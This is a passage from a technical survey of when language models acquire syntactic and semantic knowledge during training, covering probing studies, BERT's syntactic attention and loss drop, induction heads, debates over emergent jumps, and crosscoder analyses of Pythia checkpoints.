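At 131,072 tokens per step, the steep phase runs from about 0.13 to 1.3 billion tokens. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues equate step 10,000 with 133 million tokens, about a tenth of the 1.3 billion calculated here. During the steep phase, the subspaces turned by around 45° from one checkpoint to the next. At the end of training, they still turned by 5 to 20°, although most scores had levelled off long before.

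The subspaces for parts of speech and dependencies overlapped strongly, and coreference also overlapped with them at first. Coreference may therefore depend partly on the same grammatical information, which makes it a doubtful example of a semantic task. The overlap between related tasks was clearest from about step 10,000 to step 100,000 and weakened later. The five runs, each with a different seed, learned the tasks on a similar schedule and had nearly the same scores, but their subspaces for the same task were more than 80° apart.

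The paper's abstract emphasises that BERT acquires syntactic knowledge rapidly, after 0.5% of training. But BERT learned topic just as early, and it learned dependencies, a syntactic task, more slowly.

### Why the dates disagree

Part of the conflict comes from whether learning is dated by when a score starts to improve or when it levels off. In BERT, most tasks began their main improvement in the same phase, as Chiang and colleagues' account would predict, but several semantic tasks levelled off later, as Nikoulina and colleagues found. Even in Chiang and colleagues' own ALBERT results, the score for semantic roles peaked after the syntactic scores had stopped improving.

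The time scale also matters. Chiang and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 1,000 steps, but they say only that the syntactic rise happened within the first 100,000. In BERT, that interval includes the plateaus for parts of speech, dependencies and coreference, which are up to 90,000 steps apart. A RoBERTa step in Liu and colleagues' run covers about 127,000 tokens, almost the same as a MultiBERT step. Their date of 200,000 steps for linguistic tasks is therefore much later than step 10,000. But they required 97% of the best score, averaged over several tasks, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues required only 90% for parts of speech.

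Thresholds set at a percentage of the final score also give earlier dates to tasks with high starting scores. Suppose the score on task A rises from 60 to 95 and the score on task B from 10 to 50, and at every step both tasks have completed the same share of their improvement. Task A reaches 90% of its final score, 85.5, after 73% of its improvement, while task B reaches 90% of its final score, 45, only after 87.5%. Task A therefore gets an earlier date even though the network learns both at the same pace. This is a concern for BERT because probes on the untrained network already scored above 60 on parts of speech and coreference. It makes the early date for parts of speech less convincing, but the late date for coreference more convincing, because coreference was late despite its high starting score.

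A score can also stop rising because the task is nearly solved. Part-of-speech scores levelled off at around step 10,000, but codelength continued to fall, so the information was still becoming easier to extract. A linear probe can't solve question answering, so its flat score on that task does not show when, or whether, BERT acquired the relevant information.

Task difficulty may explain more than the distinction between syntax and semantics. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well by identifying the word, but new names of people and companies keep appearing throughout training. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues divided the scores by label, those for times and numbers stopped improving at around step 10,000, while those for people and organisations continued to improve. All four are types of named entity, so the semantic nature of the task can't explain why only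 two were late. Some syntactic scores were also late to level off. Those for nouns kept rising after those for other parts of speech had levelled off, and those for links between clauses levelled off only towards step 100,000.

Nikoulina and colleagues describe their result both as syntax before semantics and as simple tasks before complex ones. Another of their experiments suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. When they removed weights from trained networks, constituent scores fell faster than part-of-speech scores, which they took to mean that labelling constituents requires a larger network. Yet scores on both tasks were near their peak early in training. Separating the two explanations would require syntactic and semantic tasks with similar numbers of labels, starting scores and final scores.

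Another source of disagreement is the choice of layer. Chiang and colleagues' main results come from layer 8 of ALBERT's 12 layers. Layers near the output at first scored lower than layers near the input, then overtook them and later declined. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead let each probe learn how much weight to give every layer. The most useful layers changed until about step 500,000, moving towards the input for topic and towards the output for sentiment and inference. The decline in semantic role scores at layer 8 of ALBERT may therefore mean only that the information became easier to read from other layers.

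Saphra and Lopez's LSTM learned topic late and BERT learned it early, but the studies differed in both model and task. The LSTM had to carry topic information forward word by word, whereas BERT could use the whole passage at once. Saphra and Lopez's taggers distinguished 100 Wikipedia articles, while Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probes distinguished 20 internet discussion groups. A single word such as "goalie" may be enough to identify a hockey group, so the early result in BERT could reflect knowledge of word meanings rather than an understanding of the passage.

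### Nonsense words and random labels

These dates also rely on the assumption that syntactic probes measure syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense like that in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences with known dependency trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical form. For example, "The dogs chase the cat" might become "The plonks glib the frund". The tree stays the same, so a probe that uses only grammar should do equally well on the original and altered sentences.

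Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two types of probe on the final versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using normal sentences, and tested them on nonsense. The first predicted which words are linked in the syntax tree. On nonsense, the percentage of links it got right fell by an average of 15.4 points. The second predicted how many links apart each pair of words is, and was scored by the correlation between its predictions and the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that always chose the most common tree for the sentence's length fell by 53%, from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on nonsense. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on nonsense, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

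Evidently, the probes had used word meaning to help predict the trees. A probe may learn, for instance, that dogs are likely to do the chasing. This does not mean that the networks lack syntax, since BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only the individual words and their positions on the link-prediction test. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that the fault may lie with the probes, which had not been trained on nonsense sentences. But if a dependency probe uses word meaning, part of its early rise could come from the network learning what words mean. Some of the evidence for "syntax first" would then be evidence for early lexical semantics.

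The usual check on a probe is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using its role in the sentence, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. They therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which it can do only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

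| Probe on ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe's hidden layer barely improves real accuracy but makes memorisation much easier. This supports the use of linear probes in the checkpoint studies. Liu and colleagues tried more complex probes in a pilot study and got very high scores even from an untrained RoBERTa.

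Control tasks only partly answer the objection that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell raised two years later. A probe that labels every word for a living thing as a subject could have high selectivity while using meaning instead of grammar. Knowing which things are alive doesn't help predict random tags, so its accuracy on the control task would be low. The control task is also an unnatural comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has the same tag everywhere in a control task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

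Nikoulina and colleagues argue that if researchers use the same probe at every checkpoint, any difference in score must come from the network. This holds only if the probe can memorise equally easily at every checkpoint, and Hewitt and Liang's results for different layers give reason for doubt. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. If how easily words can be identified also changes during training, the point at which a task appears to be learned could depend on whether researchers measure accuracy or selectivity.

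Liu and colleagues' BLiMP results largely avoid these problems. BLiMP doesn't require a trained probe, and the sentences in a pair usually have the same content words, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", so word meaning is little help. RoBERTa learned irregular verb forms and subject-verb agreement at least as quickly as the linear-probe tasks, though some other constructions took longer. It also quickly learned determiner-noun agreement, but a bigram model could often choose "that chair" over "that chairs" too. These results are good evidence that some grammar comes before much factual knowledge, but they don't show whether RoBERTa learned agreement before it learned what "casserole" means, because Liu and colleagues had no comparable test of word meaning.

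## A sudden loss drop and the arrival of syntax in BERT

Probes can show when grammatical information becomes readable inside a network, but not whether the network's performance depends on it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by interfering with grammatical structure inside BERT during training. They found that attention heads specialised for grammar form abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss (the average prediction error that training reduces). BERT's accuracy on grammar tests rises soon afterwards, and it stays lower if the researchers stop these heads from forming.

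### Scoring attention against a parse

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across the tokens available to it and combines their information in proportion to those weights. In fully trained BERT models, some heads put most of the weight on one type of grammatical neighbour, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

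To measure it, they compare the attention weights with a parse, which links each word to the word it depends on. In the invented sentence "Maria fed the hungry dog", "Maria" and "dog" depend on "fed", while "the" and "hungry" depend on "dog". A head's prediction for each word is the other word that shares the largest attention weight with it, in either direction. If "hungry" shares a weight of 0.6 with "dog" and at most 0.2 with any other word, the prediction is "dog", which is correct. The researchers pick the most accurate head for each type of link. The unlabelled attachment score is the percentage of all links that these heads predict correctly. If they predicted three of the four links in this sentence, the score would be 75%.

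This measure uses the parse only to choose an existing head for each type of link, so it has far less capacity than a linear probe to learn the task itself. It can still give a head credit for tracking position. A head that always attends to the next word would link "hungry" to "dog" without any sensitivity to grammar. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) apply a stricter test to heads that link verbs to their subjects, requiring the head to find the subject at least 10% more often than a guess based on the subject's most common position.

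### Structure first, grammar scores second

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three random seeds on Wikipedia and books, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. With the same batch size as the MultiBERTs, the drop lasted from about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but this batch size gives about 13 billion.)

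They date an abrupt change by finding the point t at which a curve f accelerates most:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose the attachment score at four equally spaced checkpoints is 20, 22, 45 and 50. At the second checkpoint, the next gain exceeds the previous one by 23 − 2 = 21. At the third, the difference is 5 − 23 = −18. The break is at the second checkpoint, where the difference is largest, just before the large rise. This method dates the onset without needing a threshold score, but it gives a date for any curve, even a gradual one, so it can't by itself show that a jump took place.

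The attachment score jumps first, at what Chen and colleagues call the structure onset, and levels off while the loss is still falling steeply. BLiMP accuracy jumps next, at the capabilities onset, and the loss curve then flattens. Between the two onsets, BERT's internal representations become more complex on several measures, although they become simpler for most of the rest of training.

So internal grammatical structure comes before grammatical behaviour, but this doesn't show that grammar comes before meaning. Scores on GLUE, a benchmark with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, jump at the same time as the attachment score, before the break in BLiMP accuracy. The GLUE scores come from checkpoints trained further on these tasks, so they measure what BERT could learn from each checkpoint with a little labelled data.

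The timings are also hard to compare with those from probes. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' very similar runs, most of the gain on dependencies came before step 10,000. Dependencies may become readable to a probe before the heads specialise. Or those runs may just have learned faster, since the attachment score in the MultiBERTs has levelled off by the first public checkpoint, at step 20,000.

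### A penalty and a reward

To test whether BERT needs this structure, Chen and colleagues first ran an automatic parser over Wikipedia. They then added a term to the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens, and the sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words. For each pair of words i and j, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the largest from j to i. With a positive λ, this attention increases the loss, so training reduces it, while a negative λ has the opposite effect. If the two weights are 0.9 and 0.3 and λ is 0.001, the pair adds 0.0012 to the loss.

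The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps, with GLUE and BLiMP scores out of 100.

| Setting | Loss, 100,000 / 300,000 | GLUE, 100,000 / 300,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 / 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 / 1.55 | 74 / 74 | 74 / 75 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | 59 / 63 | 74 / 77 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | 69 / 73 | 67 / 62 |
| Penalty until step 3,000 | 1.75 / 1.55 | 74 / 75 | 75 / 76 |

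When the penalty is permanent, neither onset is clearly visible and BLiMP accuracy stays lower. Accuracy is still above the 50% expected from guessing, but common word pairs are enough to solve some BLiMP items.

The penalty seems to harm grammar in particular, beyond making the model worse at predicting words. After 300,000 steps, the penalised model's loss is 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary model's at 100,000 steps, but its BLiMP accuracy is 62% instead of 74%. The gap is uncertain because the standard error on the 62% is five points.

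With the reward, BERT improved faster at first but had a much worse loss later, with little or no gain on BLiMP. BERT may need only a certain amount of the structure. This fits the rewarded runs, where the break in the BLiMP accuracy curve came before the attachment score had levelled off. If all 25 finished MultiBERTs had enough of the structure, that would also explain why Chen and colleagues found no correlation between attachment scores and BLiMP accuracy across them.

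### Why brief suppression helped

With the permanent penalty in place, the loss started to fall quickly at around step 6,000, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues concluded that BERT was learning an alternative strategy, which normally competes with the grammatical one. To identify it, they hid one word in short passages of different lengths and measured how well BERT could restore it. The penalised model improved first on the longest passages and then on progressively shorter ones. It also attended less to nearby words. They interpreted this as a sign that the model relied on the meaning of distant words instead of local syntax.

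This roughly reverses the progression from short to long contexts in the n-gram comparisons. The penalty may be directly responsible, because grammatically linked words are often close together, and penalising attention between them makes nearby context harder to use. Still, the ordinary runs used the same text, so the text alone does not determine the order in which a network learns to use near and distant words. It is less clear whether the distant words contributed meaning or only indicated which words tend to occur in the same passage.

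Lifting the penalty at step 3,000, before the alternative strategy took hold, made the grammatical structure form earlier and jump higher than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias. In their account, a network that settles on a simple grammatical strategy early may neglect other useful patterns. A short delay gives it time to learn some of them, and they also help it acquire the grammatical structure.

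The results depended heavily on when the researchers lifted the penalty. Models did worst on every measure when it was lifted during the alternative transition, and after longer suppression the attachment score never made its usual jump. The 3,000-step penalty had a small benefit, and the comparison at step 100,000 somewhat favours it because the researchers chose that setting for its lowest loss at that step. Even there, GLUE and BLiMP scores were not significantly better, and by step 300,000 the advantage in loss had disappeared. Brief suppression sped up training for a while, but there is no good evidence that it ultimately produced a better model.

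### How far the causal claim goes

These experiments are stronger evidence of causation than a probe could provide. Preventing the attention structure from forming lowered grammar scores, and when the researchers changed the timing of the structure onset, the capabilities onset still followed it. But the penalty may also have affected something closely related to the structure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their target was narrow enough to make it unlikely. Penalizing attention between random pairs of words at the same distances would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the drop in scores comes from losing nearby context in general.

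The result also covers only a masked English BERT of one size, with three seeds per setting. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement jumps in Pythia-1B too, a next-token model, but this doesn't show that such models depend on the same kind of head. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) identified heads that attend more to the relevant context word after a delayed improvement on BLiMP, but this is also only a correlation.

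Timkey and Linzen intervened in GPT-2 small, a fully trained next-token model. They used sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" fits the subject, "woman", and "dusty" fits "window". They forced four attention heads that normally link verbs to subjects to attend only to "window". They scored the model's preference between the two adjectives on a scale where 1 matches its preference in a sentence about the woman alone and 0 matches its preference in one about the window alone. The intervention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated "woman" as the subject.

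These four heads also weren't clearly more important than others. In simulations that compared them with four randomly chosen heads, the random heads had the larger effect on these word pairs 12% of the time, but only 3.5% of the time on a measure that used all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information may also be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. They couldn't test the second idea because the original GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints. Their result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues', since a structure can be necessary for learning grammar without being necessary afterwards.

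### Induction heads, the other well-known jump

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar jump in 34 next-token transformers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Okafor" and makes it a more likely next token. The researchers identified these heads using sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order, so that knowledge of common word pairs wouldn't help.

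At the second "Mrs", the head has to find a token that previously followed "Mrs". The token "Okafor" doesn't initially carry that information. In the basic version of the mechanism, a head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token's predecessor into the token's own activations. "Okafor" then carries a record that "Mrs" preceded it, and the induction head can match this record with the current "Mrs". Without the previous-token head, it would have nothing to match. (GPT-2 may also use a second mechanism, in which an earlier head retrieves the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head looks one place further on.)

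This explains why one-layer models never developed induction heads. In models with more layers, the heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the smallest models. Over the same period, the models became much better at using a long context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit like the bit, based on natural logarithms) before this period and about 0.4 nats after it.

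The average loss has a visible bump at this point because the new heads affect so many predictions at once. Repeated phrases become easier to predict, while some other tokens become harder. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rises because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues also changed the transformer's design so that a head could match on a mixture of each token and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models also went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement from long context. For large models, most of the evidence that induction heads cause this improvement is correlational.

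The change may be so sudden because it requires several parts. In small networks trained on synthetic data, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed one second-layer head's attention to the induction pattern from the start. The loss then fell along a smooth exponential curve instead of staying high and dropping abruptly. With one part already in place, any improvement in the others immediately lowered the loss.

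Induction heads don't fit well into an order of tokens, then syntax, then meaning. They copy specific tokens, but they use the same rule for any token, so the rule is more abstract than a table of word pairs. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one such head also helped to translate between English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues describe this behaviour only in the trained model, so their description doesn't establish how early in training the head could translate.

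### Are the jumps real?

A gradual change can look sudden because of how researchers score it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the best-known version of this argument, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses it with a simple formula. Suppose an underlying score grows smoothly with scale s as z = a · log s + b, and a test counts as passed only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

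BLiMP accuracy counts a pair as correct only when the relative probability of the acceptable sentence is above 0.5. If that probability rose steadily from 0.46 to 0.54 on every pair at once, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the relative probability itself, and replaced the attachment score with the average attention weight on the correct words. Both curves still had clear jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) likewise found that turning points on two benchmarks of exam questions remained under continuous measures.

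The choice of horizontal axis can also make a change look more sudden than it is. If a score grows in a straight line from step 1 to step 100,000, half of the growth happens after step 50,000. On a logarithmic axis, that half takes up only the last 6% of the width, so steady growth looks like a late surge. On an ordinary axis, BERT's 10,000-step drop takes up about 3% of a 300,000-step plot and looks almost vertical. Chen and colleagues also plotted their curves against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point and the length of the path they took. The jumps remained, so unusually large weight updates can't be the whole explanation.

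Researchers can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one when checkpoints are widely spaced. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so about 40 checkpoints fall within the jump. They saved most of their larger models only each time the step count doubled. For all but the two largest of these, only one checkpoint, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The larger models' results are consistent with a sudden change but can hardly rule out a gradual one.

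Even a real jump may depend on the training settings. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the jump overlapped with the period when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was still increasing. In BERT, the learning rate stopped increasing at step 10,000, well before the drop, but Chen and colleagues accept that a different design or optimiser might make the transition smooth.

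Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, tested whether the amount of text alone could produce a jump. The number of updates and the amount of text grow together in ordinary pretraining, so the researchers separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. Across five runs per size, syntactic attention structure still appeared sharply once the dataset was large enough. They also showed, in a simplified mathematical model of attention, that heads learn the strongest patterns first and need more data to learn weaker ones. If language models behave similarly, the order in which they learn syntactic and semantic patterns may partly reflect how much text it takes to detect each one.

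The jump in BERT's grammar is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of scoring. This conclusion does not apply to every abrupt benchmark curve, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Jumps hidden in a smooth average

Conversely, a smooth loss curve can conceal sudden changes. Suppose a network learns ten skills back to back, each lowering the average loss by 0.1 over 100 steps. The average loss falls in a straight line for 1,000 steps, although the network learns every skill abruptly.

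Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes. They first look for directions in the space of the network's weights along which the average loss curves most sharply. For each token x and direction b, they then estimate how much movement in that direction changed the token's loss between two checkpoints:

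change along b ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_new − θ_old⟩

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in direction b, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. If a token's loss fell by 0.3, POLCA might divide this into a fall of 0.5 along one direction and a rise of 0.2 along another. The researchers then group tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

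The researchers tested POLCA on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a one, so carrying was a known skill to look for. When they grouped tokens by ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they used POLCA, the figure for the best group was 97%. About 36% of the POLCA groups had their breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

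Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Many of the groups matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their losses along particular directions changed suddenly at different times, while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. This suggests that a network may learn grammar in many small jumps, and that the large drop in BERT is unusual mainly because it is visible in the average loss.

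The evidence from English is weaker than the evidence from arithmetic because there is no list of the skills a model should learn from English. The researchers labelled the groups mainly by the parts of speech of each token and the three before it. These labels identify grammatical constructions well but would miss most groups of tokens with related meanings, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned those groups earlier or later. Extending the experiment to larger models would be difficult because POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation to find the directions.

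## One dictionary fitted to 32 checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of the same Pythia model and tracked how strong each feature was at every checkpoint. This method starts from the features, whereas POLCA shows when groups of tokens become easier to predict and researchers then have to work out what the network learned. Features for previous tokens formed before features for topics, and features for plural nouns formed before features for the ends of phrases. But the overall link between a feature's complexity and when it forms is weak, and it isn't evidence that models learn grammar before meaning.

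### How the crosscoder works

For a token x, each checkpoint θ produces a list of activations a^θ(x). An encoder combines the lists from all the checkpoints into a single set of feature activations f(x), and a separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's list:

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ · a^θ(x) + b_enc)

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ · f(x) + b_dec^θ

Each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of constants, and σ sets weak activations to zero. Column i of W_dec^θ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint θ, and its length is the decoder norm. Suppose a plural-noun feature has an activation of 2 on "cats". The feature adds a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction at a checkpoint where its decoder norm is 0.5, and nothing at a checkpoint where the norm is zero, even though its activation is 2 at both.

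Training minimises the loss

L(x) = Σ_θ ‖a^θ(x) − â^θ(x)‖² + λ · Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) · ‖W_dec,i^θ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Because all the checkpoints share f, a feature that is useful at only some of them would add noise to the reconstruction at the others. Both terms therefore push the feature's decoder norm towards zero at checkpoints where it isn't needed, so the norm can be used to measure the feature's presence at each checkpoint. The penalty has to include the norm because, if it depended on f alone, halving every activation and doubling every norm would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

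Ge and colleagues used tanh for Ω. Because tanh levels off, very strong activations are penalized only slightly more than strong ones. They also added a penalty for features that are active often. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation multiplied by its norm at that checkpoint exceeds a learned threshold. As a side effect, absent features keep a small positive norm instead of falling to exactly zero.

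Ge and colleagues took activations from the middle of each network, layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Of the 154 public checkpoints, they used all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 more between steps 14,000 and 143,000. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million tokens of text, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. Because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as Pythia-160M itself. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which they list as a limitation because it restricts how finely they can follow training.

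### Can a decoder norm date a feature?

A feature's dates mean little if the crosscoder treats unrelated features at different checkpoints as the same one. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages such mismatches, because unrelated features are active on different tokens and forcing them to share an activation would worsen the reconstruction. A mismatch would also produce a feature with no consistent interpretation, which they did not observe. They also trained an ordinary SAE on each checkpoint separately. The crosscoder reconstructed the activations about as well as these SAEs with a similar number of active features, although each SAE had only one checkpoint to fit. This shows that sharing features across checkpoints reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is only indirect evidence that the features match.

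To check whether the decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present, they trained a linear probe for each feature at each checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active, using only that checkpoint's activations. If the norm does measure this, the probe should make larger errors where the norm is small. The correlation between norm and probe error averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features.

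This strong relationship makes the norm a reasonable guide to when a feature is growing or fading. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the test can't show that the crosscoder found the right features. Ge and colleagues also ran the test on their smallest dictionary, with 6,144 features, whereas many of their results come from the largest. A norm can also track strength well over most of its range but be unreliable near zero, where it determines a feature's onset.

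Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give a reason to expect trouble there. They used crosscoders to compare Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after its developers trained it for chat. Many features had a norm of zero in the original model, which suggested that chat training had created them. Most of these features turned out to have been misclassified, for one of two reasons:

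- The feature was present in the original model but weaker, and the penalty shrank its norm to zero. The information then showed up in the reconstruction error.
- Other features in the dictionary already represented the same information in the original model, so the crosscoder had no use for this one there.

A simplified version of Ge and colleagues' loss, which omits the frequency penalty and the threshold, shows how the first problem could affect dates. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and its true contribution at some checkpoint has length c. With their value of 0.3 for λ, the best norm d minimises (c − d)² + 0.3 · tanh(d). If c is 1, the best norm is 0.93, so a strong feature shrinks only slightly. If c is below 0.15, the best norm is zero. A feature that grew steadily from step 500 might therefore appear to start well after that step.

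Minder and colleagues saw the problem when they used a penalty proportional to the norm. It nearly disappeared when they instead kept only the strongest activations in each batch. Ge and colleagues' penalty lies between these two, so the size of the error in their results is unknown. Shrinkage probably makes their features seem to emerge later than they do, with the largest effect on weak features.

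### The turning point near step 1,000

In the middle layers, most features follow one of two patterns. Some exist from random initialisation, and their norms drop suddenly at around step 128, recover and then slowly decay. The others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, mostly begin around step 1,000 and peak at various points afterwards. Some emergent features rise abruptly and others gradually.

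Once formed, emergent features tend to last. Most have a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are at that step or later.

Emergent features also seem to change direction sharply around step 1,000. Their directions before and after this point are nearly perpendicular, and they turn only slowly afterwards. Ge and colleagues treat this as a turning point in its own right, but it may add little to the evidence from the norms. Before an emergent feature forms, its norm is close to zero, so its direction is probably mostly noise. Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the apparent turn could mean that the feature did not exist yet. The turning point also comes near the end of the period when Pythia's learning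 rate is still increasing, which may be part of its cause.

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few emergent features have formed. Ge and colleagues propose that the network is mostly learning word frequencies and word pairs at this stage. In both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, the model's divergence from the true unigram and bigram distributions fell quickly to a low value at about the time the loss approached the entropy of these distributions. The unigram entropy is the lowest average loss a model can reach from word frequencies alone, and the bigram entropy is the lowest it can reach from the preceding token alone.

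Their divergence differs slightly from the one in the earlier n-gram comparisons. It compares how often the network predicts each token with how often the token occurs, first overall and then separately after each preceding token. A perfect network would also have a divergence near zero, because predicting "york" in the right places gives it the right overall frequency. The measure can therefore show when a network has learned these frequencies, but not when it moves beyond them. The loss is more informative about the second change, since a network can't get below the bigram entropy without using more context than the preceding token.

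Ge and colleagues call the two stages a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. The crosscoder can't establish that nothing resembling a feature forms in the first stage, although the names could suggest this. It could miss a direction that encodes word frequency, for example, because such a direction would be active on nearly every token. The penalty on frequent activation discourages features like that, and each decoder's list of constants can absorb anything that all tokens have in common. The results show only that, before step 1,000, the model forms few features that are active on a small share of tokens.

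They also measured how the features share the available space. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. At a given checkpoint, the share of a dimension that belongs to feature i is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the feature's decoder direction and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length one. Three equally long features spaced 120° apart in a plane get 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each. Together they account for two dimensions, the whole plane. If all three pointed the same way, each would get 1/3, for a total of one.

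In both models, the total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues take this to mean the features present from initialisation are squeezed together to make room for the emergent ones. The total was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its dictionary has eight features per dimension instead of 128.

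### Previous tokens, repetitions and topics

Ge and colleagues searched the dictionary of Pythia-6.9B for three types of feature to see when each type forms. They applied simple rules to the 20 text samples on which each feature was most active.

| Type | Rule | Features found | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | One preceding token accounts for over 80% of cases, but no active token accounts for 30% | 230 | Steps 1,000–5,000 |
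| Induction | Active on a token when a pair such as "Mrs Okafor" is repeated, but not at the first occurrence, in at least 20 instances | 827 | Mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | Over 4,000 activations in the 20 samples, but under 2 million in 100 million tokens | 822 | Mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |

Previous-token features form early, just after the network has learned the bigram distribution. This fits the order of the n-gram stages. A network needs only the current token to predict the next one from token pairs, but it also needs the previous token to use three-token sequences. Previous-token features would therefore become useful around the time they form.

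Ge and colleagues describe previous-token features emerging first, then induction features, then context-sensitive features. The order of the first two is much clearer than that of the last two, because they give the same broad period for induction and context-sensitive features. It is also unclear whether these periods refer to when features begin or when they become strong. The latter seems more likely, since most emergent features begin near step 1,000.

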